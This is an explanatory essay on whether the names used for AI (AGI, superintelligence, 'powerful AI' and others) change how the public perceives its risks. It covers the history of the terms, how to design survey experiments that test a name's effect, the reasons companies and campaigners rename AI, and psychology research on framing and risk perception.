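# Does renaming AI change how the public sees its risks?

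## What the names mean and how a name's effect is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the general name for computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as holding a conversation, writing software or recognising a face. Stronger forms of it, real and imagined, have other names, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence, "powerful AI" and "godlike AI". The choice of name may affect how much the public fears the technology. A joking name like "super duper AI", for example, could plausibly increase fear by suggesting something stronger than plain AI, or reduce it by sounding silly. No published study appears to have tested the phrase.

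Writers have also guessed at the effects of more serious names. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* closes with the guess that people might be slower to fear an AI apocalypse if AGI had been called "advanced complex information processing". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* suggests that people who think of a chatbot as a superintelligence may check its answers less carefully. Neither article offers data. Testing such claims takes some preparation because the names do not all refer to the same thing.

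### What the names refer to

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in their proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American that when the workshop met in 1956, some researchers lobbied for "complex information processing" instead.

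The term "artificial general intelligence" is much younger. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might change war. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The phrase spread separately, through a book on broadly capable AI that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were trying to name around 2002. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and that Shane Legg suggested the one they used. Legg had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century, but it probably confuses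 the phrase with the ambition behind it, since Goertzel knows of no use earlier than Gubrud's.

The origin of the term AGI is clearer than its meaning. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, collected six definitions in a 2026 essay, and they set different tests. OpenAI defines AGI in one place as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and in another as AI that is generally smarter than humans. The AI researcher François Chollet requires a system to learn new skills efficiently, beyond what its training data covered. Google DeepMind's definition requires it to match humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires *all* the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Pennachin and Goertzel's definition includes an inner life, with thoughts, worries and feelings. According to Keep the Future Human's *What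 are AGI and superintelligence?*, an advocacy essay, leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary from about 2023, lists some twenty definitions of the term. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) offers no definition of its own because the meaning is contested.

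These differences matter because, as Toner points out, AI has improved unevenly. Current systems are far better at some things than at others, so a system may meet one definition long before it meets another. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. On a graded scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI".

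The vagueness of "AGI" is a practical problem for surveys, because two people answering the same question may be thinking of different things, one of a chatbot they used that morning and the other of a machine that nobody has built. Still, the Institute for Law & AI fairly points out in the term's defence that nobody thinks "environmental policy" is meaningless because "the environment" is vaguely defined.

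The word "superintelligence" is older than the computer. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traced it through the Oxford English Dictionary to 1822, when it referred to God, and found that the modern sense of unusually great intelligence was established by about 1876. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its technical sense in a 1998 paper, which defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most able people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word famous and reworded the definition slightly, to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

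Nerlich also found that news coverage using the word "superintelligence" rose slightly around 2014 and very steeply from around 2022, probably because of ChatGPT. On Google Trends, searches for the word jumped most in 2020, when a film called *Superintelligence* was released. People who see the word in a questionnaire may think of the film, or of nothing in particular, rather than of Bostrom.

The dictionary's dates show that "superintelligence" was in use before the early 1950s, when Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* says the mathematician John von Neumann first used it. Von Neumann is better linked to "singularity". His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with him about technological progress heading towards some essential singularity, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the idea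 to machines smarter than people in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. They use the term for a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. This makes the singularity an event, whereas the other three terms name machines, so a pollster who replaces "AI" with "the singularity" changes what the question is about as well as its wording.

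### What perceived risk is made of

Suppose every name had one settled meaning. The claim that a name "makes people more afraid" would still be ambiguous, because a survey can ask about at least six different things:

- *believed capability*: what people think the technology can do;
- *likelihood*: how probable they think some harm is;
- *severity*: how bad they think that harm would be;
- *worry*: how much the matter troubles them;
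- *priority*: where it stands among the problems they want somebody to deal with;
- *policy support*: which laws or restrictions they would back.

A name need not change all of these in the same direction. "Superintelligence" might persuade people that the machine is extremely capable and that an accident with it would be terrible, but also sound like science fiction, so that they think the accident less likely. The Institute for Law & AI argues that terms such as AGI and superintelligence sound speculative, and that the impression that a technology is far off can delay regulation even if it is wrong.

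Opposite movements of this kind can hide each other. Imagine that under the name "AI" people rate the severity of a disaster at 5 out of 10 and its probability at 40%, and that under "superintelligence" they rate the severity at 8 and the probability at 25%. Severity multiplied by probability comes to 2.0 in both cases. A survey with a single question about "how risky" the technology is could then report that the name made no difference, when it had changed both of the beliefs behind the answer. (The figures are invented; the problem is a real one for any survey that relies on one question.)

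A belief that AI is capable is particularly easy to mistake for fear of it. A person can think AI is brilliant and still feel calm about it. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that worries about catastrophe often confuse capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is what its owners allow it to control. Someone who distinguishes the two could hear a grander name and think the AI more capable without thinking it more dangerous.

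Worry also doesn't automatically lead to support for a particular policy. A person who comes to believe that AI is very powerful may want the government to restrict it, or may want the country to build it before a rival does. Priority is a ranking of AI against other issues, so a name could make people more uneasy about AI and still leave it well below the cost of living.

Even in surveys that did not vary the name used for AI, the components do not always go together. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes a comparison of representative US samples in which both confidence in AI's capabilities and opposition to extending human rights to advanced AI systems grew between 2021 and 2023. In an early poll on AI risk, respondents favoured curbs on some kinds of AI by a wide margin but said they worried about AI only a little.

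Worry can be divided further into specific concerns. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked people in the United States about 16 of them in October 2025. A name that brings rogue machines to mind might raise one or two of these concerns and leave the others unchanged, in which case the average across all 16 would barely change.

### A new name, a new thing or a new message

People arguing about whether names matter tend to mix up cases that need different evidence. In the simplest case, only the name changes, while the thing and every stated fact about it stay the same. Half the people in a survey might read "Programs like ChatGPT, which some people call AI, can write essays and computer code." The other half would read the same sentence with "super duper AI" in place of "AI". If the second half worried less, the difference would be a **label effect**, which is a change in people's answers caused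 by the name alone.

The sentence "ChatGPT is an AGI" is a factual claim, not just a change of name. In the usual sense of AGI, it means that a machine on sale today matches people across most intellectual tasks. A listener who believes this has good reason to reconsider the dangers, so her worry may rise because of what she now thinks is true rather than because of the name itself. The same problem arises when a pollster asks one group about "AI" and another about "AGI" without defining either. The second group may well be more worried, but this may be because they know the two terms refer to different machines.

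A third case is a change in the message, which can happen without a change in the name. "AI could help doctors find cancers that they now miss" and "AI could escape human control and kill everyone" both use the word "AI" but direct attention to different consequences. Researchers call the result **emphasis framing**. If the second sentence frightens people more than the first, that is evidence of how they react to the consequences described, not of how the word "AI" or any alternative affects them.

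Real renamings are rarely so clear-cut, and the same name can be just a new label to some people but describe a different thing to others. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that some people already call Gato an AGI because that one model can do many kinds of task. They would see nothing new in calling a versatile chatbot an AGI, while anyone who reserves the term for human-level machines would take it as a very large claim. The US government's decision to call current AI systems "Super Intelligence" creates the same difficulty on a bigger scale. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* illustrates this with a reader who sees a warning about "super intelligence" in an official report and cannot tell whether it concerns ChatGPT or a hypothetical machine that outthinks everyone.

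An experimenter can narrow the gap by printing the same definition under every name, but cannot close it completely, because people draw conclusions from names. A respondent may reason that nobody would call a thing "super" unless it were impressive, and may trust that inference over the definition. The inference still counts as part of the label effect, since the name alone caused it. The shared definition does rule out the cruder possibility that one group was picturing a chatbot and the other a machine from a film.

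### The split-ballot experiment

The standard way to isolate the effect of a wording is a **split-ballot experiment**. Researchers divide respondents at random, give each group a different version of the same question, keep the rest of the questionnaire identical and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, knowledge of AI and everything else. A difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the wording. Each person sees only one version because anyone who saw both would notice the change, and many would give the same answer twice to be consistent.

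How large a difference would chance produce? Say 1,000 people read the question with "AI" and another 1,000 read it with "super duper AI", and about half of each group say that they are worried. The uncertainty in each group's percentage depends on p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who are worried and n is the number of people. For a difference between two groups the two uncertainties add up:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points

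The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error:

1.96 × 2.24 ≈ 4.4 percentage points

If 50% worry about "AI" and 47% about "super duper AI", the estimated effect is a fall of 3 points, give or take 4.4. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 7.4 points to a rise of 1.4, including no change. It would be a mistake to conclude either that the joke name reduced worry or that names make no difference, although reports of experiments often draw the second conclusion from a "non-significant" result.

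That margin applies to simple random samples. Most online surveys weight answers so that the sample resembles the population, which usually makes the estimates less precise. If weighting raises the variance by half, for instance, the margin grows from 4.4 points to about 5.4.

To plan an experiment, researchers turn the calculation round. They choose the smallest effect that they would be sorry to miss and work out how many people they need for a good chance of detecting it. The customary standard is 80% *power*, which means that if the effect is real, four experiments in five would find a statistically significant difference. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size: 1.96 to clear the significance threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of experiments clear it. With answers near 50%, the number of people per wording is

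n = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8/d)²

where d is the true difference, written as a proportion. For an effect of 3 points, d = 0.03:

n = 0.5 × (2.8/0.03)² ≈ 0.5 × 8,711 ≈ 4,356

Comparing just two names would then take roughly 4,400 people per wording, or 8,700 in all. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| True difference between two names | People needed per wording (80% power) |
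|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,568 |
| 3 points | 4,356 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

An experiment with 1,000 people per wording has 80% power only for effects of about 6.3 points or more. If the true effect is 3 points, the experiment has about a 27% chance of finding a significant difference. An estimate must be at least 4.4 points to be significant, so any experiment of that size that detects the 3-point effect exaggerates it by nearly half or more. If a journal or newspaper printed only the significant results, its readers would think names have a larger effect than they do.

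Claims about subgroups need much larger samples. Suppose someone suspects that the word "superintelligence" increases fear by 3 points more among Democrats than among Republicans. Testing this means comparing two differences, each measured on about half the sample. That takes about 17,400 people per wording, roughly four times as many as detecting a 3-point effect in the whole sample.

Most experimenters will also want to test several names on several components of perceived risk, which raises the chance of a false positive. Five names (AI, AGI, superintelligence, the singularity and super duper AI) make ten possible pairs, and comparing each pair on six components makes 60 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 60 would look significant even if the names had no effect. Researchers usually guard against this by declaring in advance which comparison they care about most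 and holding the other 59 to a stricter standard.

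## Who has renamed AI and why

No public record shows that anyone who named or renamed AI first ran an experiment to see whether the name changed how the public saw its risks. More evidence exists about their reasons for choosing the names, but much of it comes from rivals and critics, or from the namers themselves many years later.

### The Dartmouth name

John McCarthy had other names to choose from when he proposed the Dartmouth workshop in 1955. Researchers interested in thinking machines already called their work cybernetics, automata theory or complex information processing, according to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, was the most prominent of these, and its leading figure was the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

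McCarthy (1989), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, explained that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics' emphasis on analog feedback was a mistake, and he wanted neither to follow Wiener nor to argue with him. Mishra (2024), in *What's in a name?*, adds the concern that Wiener might have dominated any meeting called a cybernetics conference.

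McCarthy wrote his explanation more than thirty years after the event, and he later gave a rather different one. At the workshop's 50th anniversary, he said he had avoided the words "computer" and "computational" in deference to Wiener, who was promoting analog devices rather than digital computers. Both accounts may be true, since McCarthy may have wanted to get away from Wiener without offending him. But both are recollections, and historians have little evidence from 1955 to check them against.

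Other writers suspect the term "artificial intelligence" was meant to sell the research. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it marketing from its first use, a way to group unrelated research problems under a name that would appeal to a funder. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh (2023), in *Conjoined Twins*, describes it as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to connect their work to lofty goals and win support for it. The proposal fits this reading, since it put programming languages, neural networks and self-improving machines under one heading.

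It is less clear that the name brought in any money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the workshop $7,500, and to find out why, McCarthy suggested checking whether the foundation's staff had written a memorandum about it. He attributed the field's much larger later funding from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to good timing and to J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the agency's computing office.

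None of these accounts suggests that McCarthy considered whether the name would frighten people. In one respect the name was modest for its time. Edmund Berkeley's popular 1949 book, *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think*, treated every computer as a thinking machine, while McCarthy and his colleagues, as Haigh points out, reserved the idea of thought for harder tasks such as learning and using language. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later remarked in their standard textbook, which *the birth of articial intelligence 1956* (2018) excerpts, that "computational rationality" might have been more precise and "less threatening". They were looking back over half a century and had no data on how the public of the 1950s would have reacted to either phrase.

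### Dropping "AI" and taking it back

In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Sales then collapsed, and so did investors' interest in anything called AI. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its low around 1999. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* that some corporate teams carried on under other names. The basic idea of the expert system came back in the 1990s as "business logic".

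Until recently, researchers on neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, were also more likely to call their work machine learning, deep learning or big data than AI. Haigh thinks this was partly because the collapse had stigmatised "AI", and partly because the main AI societies favoured systems built on logic and explicit rules, so these researchers felt more at home elsewhere. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, the chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

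Some researchers who seem to have deliberately avoided the name "AI" had never used it. IBM's speech recognition group did not think of its work as AI, although ARPA classified its own speech programme that way in the 1970s. The popular idea that researchers drop the label whenever funding falls fits some periods better than others. Many histories describe a first "AI winter" in the 1970s, after the Lighthill report of 1973 criticised the field in Britain. But membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to lecture slides by Haigh.

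The people who avoided the name "AI" in these years were mostly trying to reassure funders and managers, who were afraid of wasting money rather than of losing control of a machine. The name's return has more to do with the public. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh (2025) finds the return odd because the computer industry usually sells old ideas under new names, but this time it used an old name to sell new technology.

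He thinks this is because most people know artificial intelligence from films and novels, whereas "machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical and unfamiliar. He argues that if somebody warned that large language models will kill us all, listeners would ask how, but a warning about artificial intelligence needs less explaining to anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film. He also thinks the name "artificial intelligence" leads customers to expect the strict logic of a film computer, and so to trust a chatbot's invented facts.

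Those are quite specific predictions about the effect of a label, but Haigh supports them with cultural history rather than evidence from audiences. The history cannot show whether they are right, because the name returned while the technology was improving quickly. By the time most people were hearing about "AI" every day, many were also using ChatGPT, and either could have changed their minds about the risks.

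### The retreat from "AGI"

OpenAI was once among the keenest promoters of the term AGI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas" and that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because, as Newsio (2025) reports, companies were defining it differently. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

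Goldman connects the change of mood with GPT-5, which OpenAI released early that month and many people found disappointing. This may explain why other people turned against the term "AGI", but it doesn't fit Altman very well, because he was disparaging the term months earlier, while he was also promising AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* describes an interview published on 5 January in which he called AGI "a very sloppy term". AI Magazine (2025) reports that he said at a conference in June that the question of what AGI is mostly doesn't matter.

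The heads of other AI companies had their own replacement terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he objected that "AGI" was imprecise and had become associated with hype and science fiction. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began to describe Meta's goal as "personal superintelligence". Within days Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, was talking about "humanist superintelligence". In *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, Siegler quotes both men and finds it hard to tell what either phrase adds.

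Altman turned to "superintelligence" and "singularity". In January 2025 he posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side". In June he published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, arguing that the great change had already begun and felt less strange than people might have expected. Like Zuckerberg's and Suleyman's phrases, his title puts a comforting adjective in front of a noun that sounds enormous.

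#### Explanations for the change

The companies usually explain the change by saying that "AGI" is vague. That complaint is fair, since definitions of AGI conflict, but the term was just as vague in 2023, when OpenAI used it freely. "Superintelligence" is no clearer, and Siegler quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article that treats the two terms as synonyms. A wish for precision would explain why Altman recommended OpenAI's five levels of capability in his January interview, but not why he or anyone else replaced one disputed term with another.

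A second possible reason is legal. According to reporting by Steven Levy of *Wired*, on which Siegler relies, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, let OpenAI deny Microsoft the technology for a new model if two conditions were met. First, OpenAI's board had to determine that the model met its charter's definition of AGI, which Microsoft could challenge only by suing. Second, the model had to pass a test called "sufficient AGI", the source of the $100 billion figure. OpenAI had to produce evidence that the model would generate profits on that scale, and Microsoft had to agree, though it could not unreasonably refuse.

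This gave OpenAI a reason to keep the definition loose. Altman admitted to Levy in 2023 that the standards were vague and said they gave the board "a lot of control". According to Goldman, *Wired* also reported that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder to declare AGI later. Microsoft had the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed talk of an approaching AGI moment as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

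The contract therefore explains much of how the two companies treated the definition of AGI, but less about why Altman would belittle the term, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had achieved AGI. Siegler suggests that Altman switched to "superintelligence" because AGI had become a source of tension with Microsoft, but also notes that Altman soon went back to using "AGI" quite often.

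Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prevented it from working on AGI, and Siegler suspects that "humanist superintelligence" offered it a way round the restriction. On 28 October 2025, the two companies announced new terms that allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. Suleyman kept the phrase for the research team he launched the following month, so it must have been useful to him for some other reason as well.

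That reason may have been public fear. Suleyman contrasted his phrase with worries about an "AI-god" that might squash humanity, and Zuckerberg contrasted his with other laboratories' wish to automate all economically productive work. Both men were apparently addressing people who were anxious about AI. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, accused Altman in comments to Goldman of disowning the term to avoid regulation while continuing to build ever more powerful models. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

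Tegmark may be right about the motive, but Goldman's article cites no document or insider to confirm it. Fear is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a company that only wanted to calm people would hardly replace "general intelligence" with a word for something far cleverer than any human, or choose a phrase like "powerful AI."

Siegler thinks that without agreed definitions all of this is "just marketing". Marketing would explain the grand names. Meta was trying to recover from the poor reception of its Llama models and spending heavily to hire researchers away from companies such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Superintelligence may excite recruits and investors for the same reasons it alarms members of the public. But marketing is too easy an explanation, because it could explain adopting "AGI", dropping it and picking it up again. It also leaves open which buyers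 a company has in mind and what it hopes they will believe.

On this evidence, the complaint about vagueness was real, but the companies had tolerated the vagueness for years. The contract mattered mainly to OpenAI and Microsoft. Fear probably influenced the choice of adjectives more than the choice of nouns.

### Names proposed by people who want to reduce the risks

People who work to prevent AI catastrophes also argue about names, and they are unusually open about wanting to influence their audience. Much of their discussion is about how to avoid putting off officials and other non-specialists. Many of them avoid "superintelligence" with these audiences because they expect it to sound like science fiction. Some object to "AGI" for the same reason, and add that drawing attention to AGI might encourage more people to race to build it.

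"Advanced AI" is a popular alternative because it is plain and neutral, though speakers have to explain how advanced a system must be to count. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable systems at any given time. Its supporters expect it to be well received in Washington, where "frontier" recalls John F. Kennedy's New Frontier and suggests discovery. The word can also recall colonial expansion. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named their joint industry body the Frontier Model Forum, so a campaigner who uses the word may sound closer to the industry than she is.

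The predictions about "powerful AI" go in both directions. The phrase might sound more exciting than "advanced AI", more frightening, or both, so it could encourage a race as easily as stricter precautions. Anyone who chooses it to make people careful risks having the opposite effect.

Other campaigners want a name that sounds as serious as they think the danger is. The investor Ian Hogarth warned of "God-like AI" in a newspaper essay in 2023, shortly before he took charge of the British government's taskforce on advanced models. A more recent proposal is "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI that could outthink humanity as a whole, not just the cleverest person. Its supporters worry that companies are making "superintelligence" less meaningful by applying it to systems that beat people at a few tasks. They reason that a clumsier name will keep its meaning better because people won't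 want to use it casually.

Some of their colleagues disagree. One objection is that "superintelligence" already has the right meaning and that they should defend it. Another is that whether an AI overwhelms humanity depends on the world's defences as well as the machine's intelligence, so the phrase mixes up two things. "Takeover-capable AI" would avoid this by naming the danger directly, and so would also serve as a warning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who has less patience with the subject, told Goldman that a system smarter than any human is dangerous whatever people call it.

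### Names proposed by critics of the hype

Another group thinks the existing names make AI sound too impressive. Bender argues that using one label for chess programs, translation software and chatbots creates the illusion of a single flexible mind, so the chatbots' fluency lends credibility to unrelated products. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, thinks the term "artificial intelligence" encourages people to project human qualities onto algorithms. They may then take a brilliant performance at one task as a sign that general, humanlike intelligence is close.

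The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested "applied statistics" as a less misleading name. In *Why Do I Advocate for the General Use of the Term*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Boško Pešić recommends "so-called artificial intelligence". He predicts that this phrase would temper unrealistic expectations, make the technology less mysterious and return responsibility to human beings. He gives no evidence for these effects, and listeners might take the phrase as sarcasm.

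The deflating names are not neutral either. Calling AI "applied statistics" makes a claim about how the systems work. Haigh objects that this claim would have been false of the methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s, which did not draw on statistics. Adding "so-called" denies that the machine is really intelligent, so it changes the message as well as the name.

Critics use their strongest language for AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology companies, calls it "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute argues that constant talk of AGI makes the industry's plans seem inevitable, because if one company does not build it, another will. In its view, this keeps investors paying for data centres and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm that current systems do. It cites Schmidt, who has played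 down AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so it is better to bet on building AI that might.

AI Now thinks warnings of human extinction feed the same hype, because they also describe the technology as all-powerful. Haigh says the same of the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that hundreds of AI specialists signed in 2023. He calls it "critihype", a borrowed word for criticism that advertises what it criticises.

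The case for calling AGI talk hype rests partly on doubts about the technology. AI Now cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Opinion may well have changed since. If the researchers were right, the companies' forecasts were too bold, but it wouldn't follow that the word "AGI" had misled anyone.

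O'Shaughnessy's evidence is more relevant. He observes that the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence. When Altman testified to Congress that year, he proposed licences for future systems and said little about the privacy and copyright problems of the ones he was already selling. These examples suggest that focusing on future systems can draw attention away from present ones, but they don't show that the choice of name has this effect. The same thing could have happened if everybody had said "advanced AI".

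The critics and the campaigners make opposite predictions about regulation. Tegmark thinks companies escape it by dropping the term AGI, because people then forget how powerful the planned systems are. AI Now thinks companies escape it by using the term, because people are then too dazzled to regulate the systems they already have. Both could be right if the term increases support for regulating future AI and reduces support for regulating today's. The public statements of Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman cannot settle this, because they are evidence only of what the speakers wanted people to think and not of how the public responded.

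## Why a name might change perceived risk

Psychologists have proposed several ways that wording could affect how people judge risk, and any of them might apply to the names companies and campaigners choose for AI. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, such as epidemics, food additives and nuclear power. Some of the best-known findings have replicated better than others.

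### Equivalent wordings

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). University students in the United States and Canada were asked to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain outcome. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of that group chose the certain outcome.

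If 200 people out of 600 survive, 400 die, so the two groups had the same options. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people tend to avoid gambles when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses. Researchers call this *equivalence framing* because the two versions state the same facts, unlike in emphasis framing, where the versions give different facts.

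The psychologist David Mandel questioned whether readers take the two versions to be equivalent. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme look better, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which makes it look worse. Mandel's results suggested that the effect shrinks or disappears when the wording rules out that reading. But Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the experiment with precise wording and still found the effect, as they reported in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada.

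A difference of 50 percentage points makes it more plausible that a name could matter too. But the epidemic problem is little help in predicting which name for AI would frighten people most, because "superintelligence" does not restate "AI" as a loss in the way that 400 deaths restate 200 survivors. Tversky and Kahneman also measured which programme people chose, not how dangerous they thought the disease was.

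### The feeling a name evokes

The *affect heuristic* is more directly about risk. It is the habit of judging how risky a thing is by the good or bad feeling it evokes, which is quicker than weighing the evidence. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) used it to explain why people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has few benefits. In the real world, a very dangerous technology usually has large benefits, because otherwise people would ban it. They suspected that people derive both judgements from a single feeling about the technology.

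If so, the pattern should be stronger when people have no time to think. The researchers asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, and gave about half of them roughly five seconds for each rating. For each item they calculated the correlation between perceived risk and benefit, which averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. The difference was especially large for alcoholic drinks (−0.71 against 0.07). When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline significant.

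In another experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage discussed only risks or only benefits. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not discuss benefits.

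Individual trials varied a lot around these averages. The passage moved the rating it addressed, either risk or benefit, in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In 45% of those, the other rating also moved as the researchers expected, so the full predicted pattern appeared in about 23% of all trials.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They mostly confirmed the result, with one exception:

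| What the passage claimed | Average change in the other rating, in points |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Perceived benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Perceived benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Perceived risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Perceived risk did not rise (it fell by 0.14) |

Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. People might reach the same answers by reasoning, or take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

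Both teams also changed what people knew about each technology, not its name. Their results imply a label effect only if a name can evoke a strong enough feeling without new information. That is plausible for "superintelligence". Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, calls the title of Bostrom's book on the subject "ominous". But an investor may find the same word thrilling, and the affect heuristic would then lead him to see more benefit and less risk. If the name frightened some people and reassured others, a survey could show no average change.

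### Names that are hard to read

A name might also affect people through *processing fluency*, which is how easily they can read or understand it. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, reasoned that because familiar words are easy to read, people may mistake an easy name for a familiar one. Since people tend to think familiar things are safe, they may then conclude that whatever has the name is safe.

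To test this, Song and Schwarz invented ten food additives with 12-letter names and asked 20 students to rate them from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful). Additives with names that were hard to pronounce, such as "Hnegripitrom", averaged 4.12, while those with easier names, such as "Magnalroxate", averaged 3.70. Among another 15 students, the averages were 4.76 and 3.68. These students also thought the additives with hard names were newer, which statistically explained part of the difference in perceived harm.

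A further experiment, on 35 students, tested whether hard-to-pronounce names seem risky just because they are unpleasant to read. If so, such a name should also make an amusement-park ride sound less fun. Instead, the students expected rides with names like "Vaiveahtoishi" to be more adventurous than rides with names like "Chunta" (4.04 against 3.06) and more likely to make them sick (4.35 against 3.02). This result is hard to explain with the affect heuristic, under which a name that makes something sound more dangerous should also make it sound less attractive.

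These experiments were very small and used very few names. Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka tried to extend them but came to doubt the main finding, as they explained in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017). They could usually reproduce the original result with the original additive names, but had trouble doing so with new names they made up. Bahník's thesis describes their seven studies in detail.

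In one study, 572 people rated a random selection from the ten original names and 50 new ones, which the researchers made by changing two letters in the names of real medicines. For the original names, each step towards "hard to pronounce" on a five-point scale raised perceived harm by 0.48 points. For the new names, the increase was 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same pattern appeared in a study of Czech participants, who thought that substances with hard new names were newer but not more harmful. This suggests that the theory is wrong to assume that people automatically see unfamiliar things as dangerous.

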